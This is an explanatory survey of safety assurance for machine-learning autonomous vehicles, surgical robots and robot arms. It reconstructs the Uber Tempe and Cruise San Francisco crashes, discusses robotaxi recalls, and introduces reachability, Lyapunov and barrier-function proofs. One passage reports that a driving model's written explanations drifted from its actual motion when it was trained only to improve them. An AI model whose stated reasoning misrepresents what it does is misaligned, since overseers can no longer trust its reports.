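# Safety of autonomous vehicles, medical robots and robot arms that use machine learning near people

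## What are these machines, and what would a safety guarantee say?

Self-driving cars, surgical robots and robot arms repeatedly sense their surroundings, choose a movement and make it. For most of their history, engineers wrote the rules for each step by hand. Increasingly, they use a learned component instead, a neural network whose behaviour comes from training data. Machines with learned components now drive in city traffic and, in experiments, operate on living animals, so an error in the network can cause an injury within a second or two. Engineers have long been able to prove some machines safe, but those proofs need a model of the machine, a measurement of its position and motion, and an exact requirement, and a learned component often supplies none of these.

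In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort robots into three generations. From the 1950s to the 1970s, robots replayed fixed motions with no feedback from sensors. Robots of the following decades had cameras and force sensors but reacted by if-then rules. Since the 2010s, robots have learned from experience and applied what they learned to new tasks. An arm that replays fixed motions can kill someone who walks into its path, but people can know that path in advance. Learning makes a robot less predictable but lets it cope with objects and streets that nobody described to it.

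### One cycle, from camera to brake

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic design of a driverless car. The car carries cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects and lane markings and places the car on a map. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, prediction software estimates where they will be over the next few seconds. Planning then happens at three levels: a mission planner picks the route, a behavioural planner decides whether to keep going or give way, and a trajectory planner works out the exact path. A control program converts that path into brake, throttle and steering commands. As the car slows, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats.

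Learned models can now handle perception, prediction and planning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects, and a second that handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A conventional controller usually handles the last step, following the chosen path.

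*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has timings for a cycle of this kind. The network takes in images from two forward cameras and the car's own recent motion. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second ahead: an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply to turn. Ordinary equations of motion unroll these into a path. The speed at each step, for instance, is

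v(i+1) = v(i) + 0.1 · a(i),

where a(i) is the acceleration the network chose. On a high-end graphics processor the computation took 99 milliseconds, of which 70 went on writing a short explanation in English before the path came out. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in that time, before the brakes have done anything. The version that writes no explanation needs 29 milliseconds, or 40 centimetres.

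Control engineers call the physical thing under control the *plant*. Here it is the car, with its mass, tyres and laws of motion. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the plant and its surroundings at one moment, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. The *controller* chooses the next command. Every command changes the world, and the next sensor reading reflects the change, so the whole arrangement is called a *closed loop*.

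*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the state in the control loop. The camera turns the true state s into an image, and the network estimates s from that image. The controller receives only the estimate. If the network places a pedestrian two metres too far away, even a perfect controller will brake for the wrong position. Much of the research on learned components concerns this error, including work on perception contracts. A perception contract is a stated limit on how far the estimate may be from the true state.

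The loop also explains why a network can look accurate in tests and still drive badly. In an open-loop test, developers compare the network's path with a recording of a human drive, and the network's path has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle follows the network's path, so a small steering error moves the camera, the next image is a little unusual, and the next error may be larger. On difficult recorded clips, the best of six paths from Alpamayo-R1 was on average 0.87 metres from the human's. In closed-loop simulation of 75 hard scenarios, the model left the drivable area in 11 percent, a figure nobody could have calculated from the open-loop result.

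### The same parts in an arm and in an operating theatre

In a factory arm, the plant is a chain of joints plus whatever the gripper holds. Sensors in the joints measure the angles directly, so that part of the state is easy to obtain. But the arm needs a camera to locate the parts on the bench and a person reaching across it, and there it has the same difficulty as the car.

In surgery, the plant includes tissue, which stretches, bleeds and differs from patient to patient, so equations describe it much less accurately than they describe a car. The control cycle is otherwise similar. In *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026), the learned controller receives a stereo image from the endoscope and the robot's own position readings, and returns the next movement of the instruments.

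In hospitals, however, surgeons still control the robots, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Learned control remains mostly in laboratories. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 160 demonstrations of an assistant's job in suturing, which is to grab the thread, pull it and let go at every stitch. In a live trial beside a surgeon, their best network completed 92 percent of stitches. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot trained on 849 demonstrations from live operations. It completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon sharing control.

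### What happens when the parts merge

The classic pipeline has separate stages, so an engineer can stop it between perception and planning and check whether the pedestrian is on the list of objects. Over the past decade or so, driving systems have moved toward *end-to-end* models, which *BLUE* (2026) describes as mapping sensor inputs directly to driving actions.

The term "end-to-end" is slightly misleading. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that it names a way of training, not an architecture. Training passes the error in the final path backward through the whole network and adjusts every part together. The parts can stay separate, but they come to exchange strings of numbers whose meaning no engineer chose. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, defends this by arguing that nobody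 can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. He may well be right, but that is a problem for anyone who wants a safety proof, because a proof needs a defined state, which is a list of variables.

The merger goes furthest in a *vision-language-action model*, one large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically train it on recorded demonstrations, each containing images, a sequence of movements and an instruction that states the goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026). In the usual layout for an arm, shown in *CogACT2* (2026), a vision-language model already trained on images and text encodes the scene and the instruction, and a second network converts the result into movements. Driving versions are similar. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo, one decoder writes the reasoning and another generates steering and acceleration (*Latency Analysis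 and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026).

Engineers can read the network's written reasoning, but it may not match how the vehicle moves. When NVIDIA rewarded the Alpamayo-R1 network only for better explanations, the explanations improved, but a score for agreement between explanation and motion fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.85. The written reasoning helps with debugging, but it is no substitute for a measured state.

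Driving models vary widely in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The camera-only network in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has 68 million and can be trained in under a day on one eight-processor machine. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion, and NVIDIA intends it as a teacher for compact models that fit in a vehicle.

Companies disagree about how much explicit structure to keep in their driving software. Waymo's network outputs explicit objects and road layout alongside its learned numbers, so that other software has something to check. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a pure end-to-end design risks failures nobody can explain, and describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Because that layer is itself partly learned, its approval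 does not prove that a path is safe. In their public accounts, Tesla and Wayve favour a single network. Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than the companies admit, and points to a "safety expert" subsystem in Wayve's own diagram.

### What the requirement has to be

A guarantee needs a *specification*, a requirement precise enough to check with mathematics or a program. Mitra and colleagues use the example of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. If cte is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and d is the greatest distance allowed, the specification is that |cte| ≤ d at all times.

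Safe driving can rarely be specified by a single inequality, and the rules of driving can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example in Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while another forbids crossing a double white line. A driver who meets a badly parked car on a narrow road must break one of these rules. A human driver just edges past, but somebody must decide beforehand which rule a program should break.

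The taxiway requirement is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. A performance goal concerns how well the machine does its job, such as how soon the car arrives, how smoothly it brakes, or how many stitches the robot finishes. A machine can satisfy one without the other. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every safety property of driving but is useless. The 92 percent of stitches completed is a performance figure, and it doesn't show what the gripper did in the other 8 percent, which a patient would want to know.

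Safety also differs from reliability, which is the tendency of parts to keep working as their designers intended. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with three sound functions. A planner chose the path. A safety system braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed, to protect the mechanism. When the car had to make a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept it from following the sharp path. It headed for the barrier, and the safety system braked. Lower speed tightened the steering limit further, so the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. No part had failed. The problem came from an unlucky choice of parameters and appeared only when the three functions interacted in that manoeuvre.

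Every specification also needs to state the system's *operational design domain*, the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Mitra and colleagues survey work in which researchers computed ranges of ambient light and sun angle within which a vision-based landing system's landing was safe. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained or tested and those in which it is used. In the rabbit operations, for example, a network that was supposed to recognise the current phase of the surgery failed on images from the endoscope actually in use, and the surgeon had to select the phase by hand.

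When a machine leaves its domain or detects a fault, it needs a *safe state*, a condition it can fall back to without endangering anyone. For a car, that usually means standing still off the road, but getting there can be dangerous. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi in San Francisco whose perception software made an error in assessing the situation. The planner then began to pull over when the car should have stayed put, and the car dragged a pedestrian across the street. The safe state is also unclear for surgical robots, since freezing with an instrument deep in tissue may not be safe.

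### Four kinds of assurance

People use "guarantee" for promises of very different strength. For example, an engineer might say four things about the requirement that a car with a camera-based steering system stay in its lane.

The strongest guarantee is **a proof for all cases of a model**: "From every starting position within half a metre of the lane centre, and with every camera error up to 20 centimetres, the modelled car never crosses the line." Classical tools for such proofs include reachable sets, which collect every state the system could get into, and barrier functions, which define a boundary around safe states that the modelled system cannot cross. The proof covers infinitely many situations, which no test programme could do, but it applies to the real car only if the model's assumptions hold. If worn tyres grip less than the equations assume, or low sun pushes the camera error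 to 40 centimetres, the car can leave the lane even though the theorem is still true. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

**A proved bound on probability** allows for rare failures: "In this model, the probability of leaving the lane during a one-minute drive is at most one in a million." In one method that Mitra and colleagues survey, researchers first count how often the perception network mistakes one state for another on a set of labelled images. They turn the counts into probabilities, add these to a model of the car and its controller, and use a program to compute the chance of ever reaching a bad state. The computation is exact, but the input probabilities are estimates, to which one group added confidence intervals. The bound therefore depends on the model's assumptions and on whether the images resemble what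 the car will meet on the road.

**A statistical bound from samples** can be computed without modeling the network's internals: "After 3,000 random simulated drives without a lane departure, we have 95 percent confidence that fewer than one such drive in 1,000 will include a lane departure." This is because a system that failed once in 1,000 drives would complete 3,000 without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. The bound holds if the drives are independent, if they come from the same mix of conditions as future drives, and if nobody changes the software after the test. If the drives are simulated, the simulator must also represent real driving accurately.

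**A good test record** describes past performance. According to Waymo, for example, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver as of August 2026. Turning that record into a statistical bound requires assumptions about how closely future driving will resemble past driving. Those assumptions are harder to defend than they look, because Waymo retrains its driving system on events from the road and deploys the improved version. The miles were therefore driven by a succession of systems, rather than by the one in use today.

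This order ranks the promises by logical strength, not by how much to trust each machine. Most people would rather ride in a car with a record of 200 million miles than in one with a flawless proof about a simplified model and no miles. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assured Autonomy* that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and they ask that it state explicitly what it does and does not guarantee. In practice, developers combine different kinds of promises, such as a proof for the braking logic and statistics for the camera, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the whole machine is acceptably safe for a stated use.

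## Why does safety near people call for more than good average performance?

A low number of crashes per million miles is good news about a robotaxi fleet, but it is an average over many trips, streets and people. Machines that work near people call for a stronger assurance of safety for several reasons. The harm is physical and often permanent, bystanders never agreed to the risk, and a human supervisor may have no time to step in. Every machine in a fleet also runs the same software, so a fault in one exists in all of them. Investigators have reconstructed two accidents almost second by second, and we can use these reconstructions and the recalls of 2025 and 2026 to check how far each reason holds.

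### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, set out the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 44 mph (71 km/h). From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her.

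| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
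| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed she had the usual goal of that kind of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane is usually to travel along the lane. So for more than four seconds, the software never predicted that she would cross the road, although she was already crossing it.

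At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met the system's definition of an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

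The car had had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was 74 metres away. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, and from 20 m/s a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres. Even at 1.2 seconds some 22 metres remained. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres.

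Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributor. The driving system had logged no sensor or system failures, and NTSB's findings don't support calling the crash a neural network's failure. Unstable labels are a familiar weakness of learned classifiers, but the rules that made them so dangerous here were ordinary engineering decisions: to drop the history, to wait a second, and not to brake hard for an unavoidable crash. Uber later changed the software to keep the history and to brake in such cases. It told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

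Engineers normally improve products through repairs of this kind, but here the lesson came from a person's death. This argument from irreversible harm is strongest for failures whose first clear warning may be a death. It is weaker for most of the robotaxi incidents that led to recalls in 2025 and 2026, which injured nobody and which a company can learn from with little harm done.

### San Francisco, October 2023

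The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the earlier example of a dangerous "safe state", belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the several timelines in that analysis into one.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it were pulling away from a green light when a woman entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. While she did, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman objects that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they expect the pedestrian to do next.

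She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between two other road users. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed 6.5 metres in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car sent its first braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

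Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman replies that the industry advertises faster-than-human reactions, and that the car's sensors had recorded signs of trouble for several seconds. They are using different standards, and the first impact counts as a failure only if the car is expected to do better than an average human driver.

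The car's response after the impact was a failure by any standard. It came to a stop 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. The collision software then chose the next action according to which part of the car had been hit, which it worked out from her latest tracked position. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors could pick up only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Although one of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time, the car finally stopped because its wheels were turning unevenly,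 not because it had detected a person.

Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. It traced the dragging to the car's wrong estimate of the impact location and said a map error contributed. The car's collision protocol had acted on that wrong estimate. A learned component was shown to have contributed to the car's speeding up toward the crosswalk, but nobody has shown that one caused the dragging.

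Cruise's general record with pedestrians would not have revealed this problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed the investigation, counted 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. Such counts contain almost no information about what a car does after it has hit someone, even though they can look reassuring.

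### Whether a person can step in

People usually argue that events move too fast for a human supervisor, and in San Francisco they did. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

In Tempe, however, NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but the operator was not paying attention. Uber had also cut its test crews from two operators to one, rarely reviewed the recordings of what operators did, and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. People who watch a machine that almost never errs stop watching closely, which NTSB calls automation complacency, so a better average record leaves the supervisor less ready for a failure.

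More recent cases also give little support to relying on a supervisor. According to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 into 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas and Austin, of cars that use Avride's software. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for stopped traffic, and hit objects that stuck out into the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One crash caused a minor injury. Avride said incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage, and in August it recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

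A supervisor with plenty of time can also be wrong. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for such a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

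Koopman argues that the Cruise car should at least have needed a remote person's permission before moving again. That seems right when waiting is safe, as it usually is for a car that has just hit something. But it makes a human the last check, and that check can fail, as it did in Austin.

### One fault in every car

An average error rate does not show whether errors are spread out or happen together. Suppose that 1 percent of human drivers would misread a police officer's hand signals at a junction. In 1,000 such encounters, about ten go wrong, and the number is seldom far from ten. Now suppose that a whole fleet runs one program, and there is a 1 percent chance that the program always misreads these signals. The expected number of errors is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Real software falls between these cases because a network may respond differently to two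 similar scenes, but a fleet's errors are much more closely linked than those of 1,000 separate drivers.

A fault that is rare per mile can still cause collisions every year in a large fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, covers 950 driving systems and lists all of them as having the defect, in software dating back to October 2021. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would take at least a thousand years to cover that distance. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually.

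Testing would probably have missed an event this rare. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such an event happens once per 10 million miles, the chance of driving five million miles without one is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If it happens once per 100 million miles, the chance is 95 percent.

An earlier Cruise crash also involved a fleet-wide defect. In 2023 one of its cars ran into the back of a bus at about 10 mph, and Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* attributes this to an error in predicting how vehicles with two joined sections move. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for that crash, filed in April, lists the defect in all 300 recalled vehicles. Cruise was using a learned model for prediction by October of that year, but this doesn't establish which part of the software misjudged the bus.

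Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one correction can reach every car within days. But Waymo's experience with school buses raises doubts about whether such corrections work. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet at an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. That query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, which also notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

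The update may still have helped. A longer period, more driving and closer scrutiny would all raise the number of later reports, and nobody has published how many buses the cars stopped for correctly. In at least one of the later incidents, a human gave the car a wrong answer. But the update clearly did not end the problem, and thousands of cars kept driving for most of a year with a fault that their maker had said was fixed.

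Waymo's cars also had repeated trouble with road closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported from the NHTSA notice that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. In November, after a series of such incidents, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the next two recalls. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept going. No one was hurt in those incidents, but Waymo had no remedy yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had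 obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

Regulators mostly describe these defects in terms of the cars' behaviour. In the school-bus recall, NHTSA refers to "a software issue" without naming a network or a written rule. Waymo acknowledged that its cars had slowed or stopped for buses before wrongly going on, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA describes cars that could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. In both cases the car reacted to the hazard and then continued, which is a small clue that detection was not the whole problem. Waymo uses learned models for perception, prediction and planning, so one of them may well be responsible, but nobody has shown this publicly.

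### People who never agreed to the risk

A passenger chooses to get into a robotaxi, but the woman in Tempe and the children boarding buses in Austin made no such choice. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so lack of consent can't by itself justify holding machines to a higher standard than people. It still raises the question of who bears the risk, which an average over all trips leaves out. A fleet could make travel safer overall and still be more dangerous than human drivers near a school at eight in the morning.

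Austin's school district made this kind of demand. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official, describes the district's letter to Waymo, which cited 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school. The district told CBT News that Waymo declined. Complying would have cost Waymo a few hours of business a day. The people who made the request had no part in the decision to put the cars there and could not judge the software for themselves.

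In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time of day. No cause has been established, and a human driver might have done no better.

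People who can't refuse a risk also depend on someone else seeing the evidence for them, so even a good average safety record protects them only weakly if the manufacturer alone can inspect it. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate the San Francisco accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to rely on a video to show officials what had happened. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings.

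### Operating rooms and robot arms

Surgical patients have usually agreed to their operations, and a trained human holds the instruments, but injuries have still led to disputes over AI. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which a surgeon using TruDi punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Reports of malfunctions had risen from eight to about 100 since the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*.

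These reports are much weaker evidence than the two road investigations. The FDA does not collect them to determine causes, they may be incomplete, and a rise in their number could partly reflect more operations or more diligent reporting. Both stroke patients have sued, and their lawyers allege that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* reported that Acclarent denies the allegations and that its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the claims, and AI has not been shown to be the cause.

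The 80 percent figure, if accurate, illustrates the problem with averages, because whether one error in five is tolerable depends on where the errors occur. An error of a few millimetres in an open sinus may do no harm, but the same error beside the carotid artery can cause a stroke.

Robot arms injured people long before they used machine learning. In 1979, an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. No public investigation comparable to those of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes seems to have traced an injury by a robot arm or humanoid to a trained network. This is only weak evidence of safety, since few arms or humanoids that use trained networks have worked among the public for long.

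### The cost of waiting

The best argument against demanding guarantees is that waiting for them also kills people. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, NTSB noted that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, most of them in crashes linked to human error, and that automation could reduce the number considerably. The cost of delay is easy to estimate. If D people die each year, machines could take over a share f of the driving, and they would cause deaths at r times the human rate, then each year of delay costs roughly

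D × f × (1 − r)

lives. With D = 36,560, a tenth of the driving and half the human death rate, that comes to about 1,800 people a year. Nobody investigates those deaths as the result of a missing robotaxi, so they carry little weight in public debate. The single death in Tempe carried a great deal. Anyone who insists on proof before deployment owes an answer to this sum, and "the machine might fail in an unforeseen way" is not enough of one, because human drivers fail in thoroughly foreseen ways every day.

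But the sum depends on r, which is hard to know. Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers. Even if they do, that record comes from earlier versions of the software, and a bad update could change r for the whole fleet at once. Accidents also cause delay. Cruise took its entire driverless fleet off the road within a month of the San Francisco accident and has since stopped operating.

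More importantly, the objection counts against keeping the cars off the road until someone has proved everything about them, but much less against a narrow requirement. Uber could have left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day while it worked on the fault. If a rule had required a car that has just hit something to stay where it is until a person has looked, the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged, and the rule would hardly have delayed robotaxis. Even that rule would need an exception for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing.

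## How do control theory and formal verification guarantee safety when nothing is learned?

Engineers know how to prove that a system meets a narrow requirement. Suppose a car must stop before it reaches a fixed obstacle, and people wrote every rule in its controller. Control theorists and computer scientists have several ways to prove that the car will always stop in time, and this example is enough to show how each works.

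### The model and the requirement

The car drives at speed v toward an obstacle at distance d, so its state is the pair (d, v). Two equations describe its motion:

d′ = −v and v′ = a.

The dash means "rate of change", and a is the acceleration that the controller commands, anything from −b (full braking) up to some maximum A. The car never reverses. Under full braking it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with b = 6 m/s², that is 225/12 = 18.75 metres. Now define

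h = d − v²/(2b),

which is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from this moment on. At 30 metres from the obstacle, h is 11.25 metres. If h is negative, the car will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does.

The car's requirement is that d never falls below zero. Engineers write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) surveys the main versions. In the most common one, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the car's requirement is G(d ≥ 0). For a robot that has to reach a goal and avoid bad places, the requirement is F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad. Another version adds deadlines, so that F[4,5] means "at some point between four and five time units from now".

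Neither version can express the requirement that a way out exists at every moment, whether or not the machine takes it. Expressing that requirement takes a logic with an operator for "in some possible future". The condition h ≥ 0 is such a requirement, since it means the car could still stop.

Given a model and a requirement, engineers can either check an existing controller or compute a new one. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) gives the example of an artificial insulin pump that must keep a patient's glucose level between 70 and 200 at all times. Formal verification produces either a proof that the controller meets the requirement or a counterexample, such as a sequence of events in which glucose reaches 230 after an hour. If there is a counterexample, the designer repairs the controller, possibly introducing a new fault, and tries again. Controller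 synthesis avoids this loop but is computationally harder than verification. A program takes the model and the requirement and returns either a controller that meets the requirement by construction or, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note, evidence that no such controller exists.

### Reachable sets

A test follows the car from one starting state. A *reachable set* contains every state the car could get into from a range of starting states. Suppose the car starts 25 to 30 metres from an obstacle at 14 to 15 m/s, and its brakes deliver between 6 and 7 m/s². In the worst case it stops 25 − 15²/(2 × 6) = 6.25 metres from the obstacle, and in the best case 30 − 14²/(2 × 7) = 16 metres from it. Every other case lies in between, so these two calculations cover infinitely many tests. With more complicated equations, programs usually can't compute the set exactly, so they compute a larger one that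 certainly contains it. If the larger set stays clear of the obstacle, so does the car, but if it touches the obstacle, the calculation doesn't show whether the car is safe.

Another approach starts from the crash and works backward. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) defines the *backward reachable tube* as the set of states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. For the car, given enough time, the tube is the region where h is negative. If a poor road surface could reduce the braking to 5 m/s², the tube's edge at 15 m/s moves out from 18.75 to 22.5 metres.

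The usual way to compute the tube is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A program lays a grid over the states and initially sets the value of each grid point to its distance from failure. It then steps backward through time, working out where the best command and the worst disturbance would lead from each point and keeping the lowest value so far. The value at a point settles at the smallest distance to failure that the machine will ever reach from there under the best commands and the worst disturbances. For the stopping car, that value is h. A safe command always exists outside the tube, and the controller must choose that command on the tube's edge.

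### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can often avoid the grid by finding a single function with the right properties. The older kind is the *Lyapunov function*, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the target, and it keeps falling. For the braking car, ½v² works. Its rate of change is v × a = −bv, which is negative as long as the car moves, so the car comes to rest. We can show this without solving the equations of motion, but it doesn't tell us where the car stops.

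A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, because a quantity that starts below a dangerous level and never rises can't reach it. But Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this condition is stricter than necessary, because it forbids any rise, even to a level that is still safe. A car that had to meet this condition for ½v² could never speed up, even with an empty kilometre ahead.

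A *barrier function* guards only one level. It is non-negative on the safe region, and the controller only has to keep it from falling below zero. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a region for ever exactly when the function is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, given some smoothness conditions. For the car, the function is h, and its rate of change is

h′ = d′ − (v/b) × v′ = −v − (v/b) × a.

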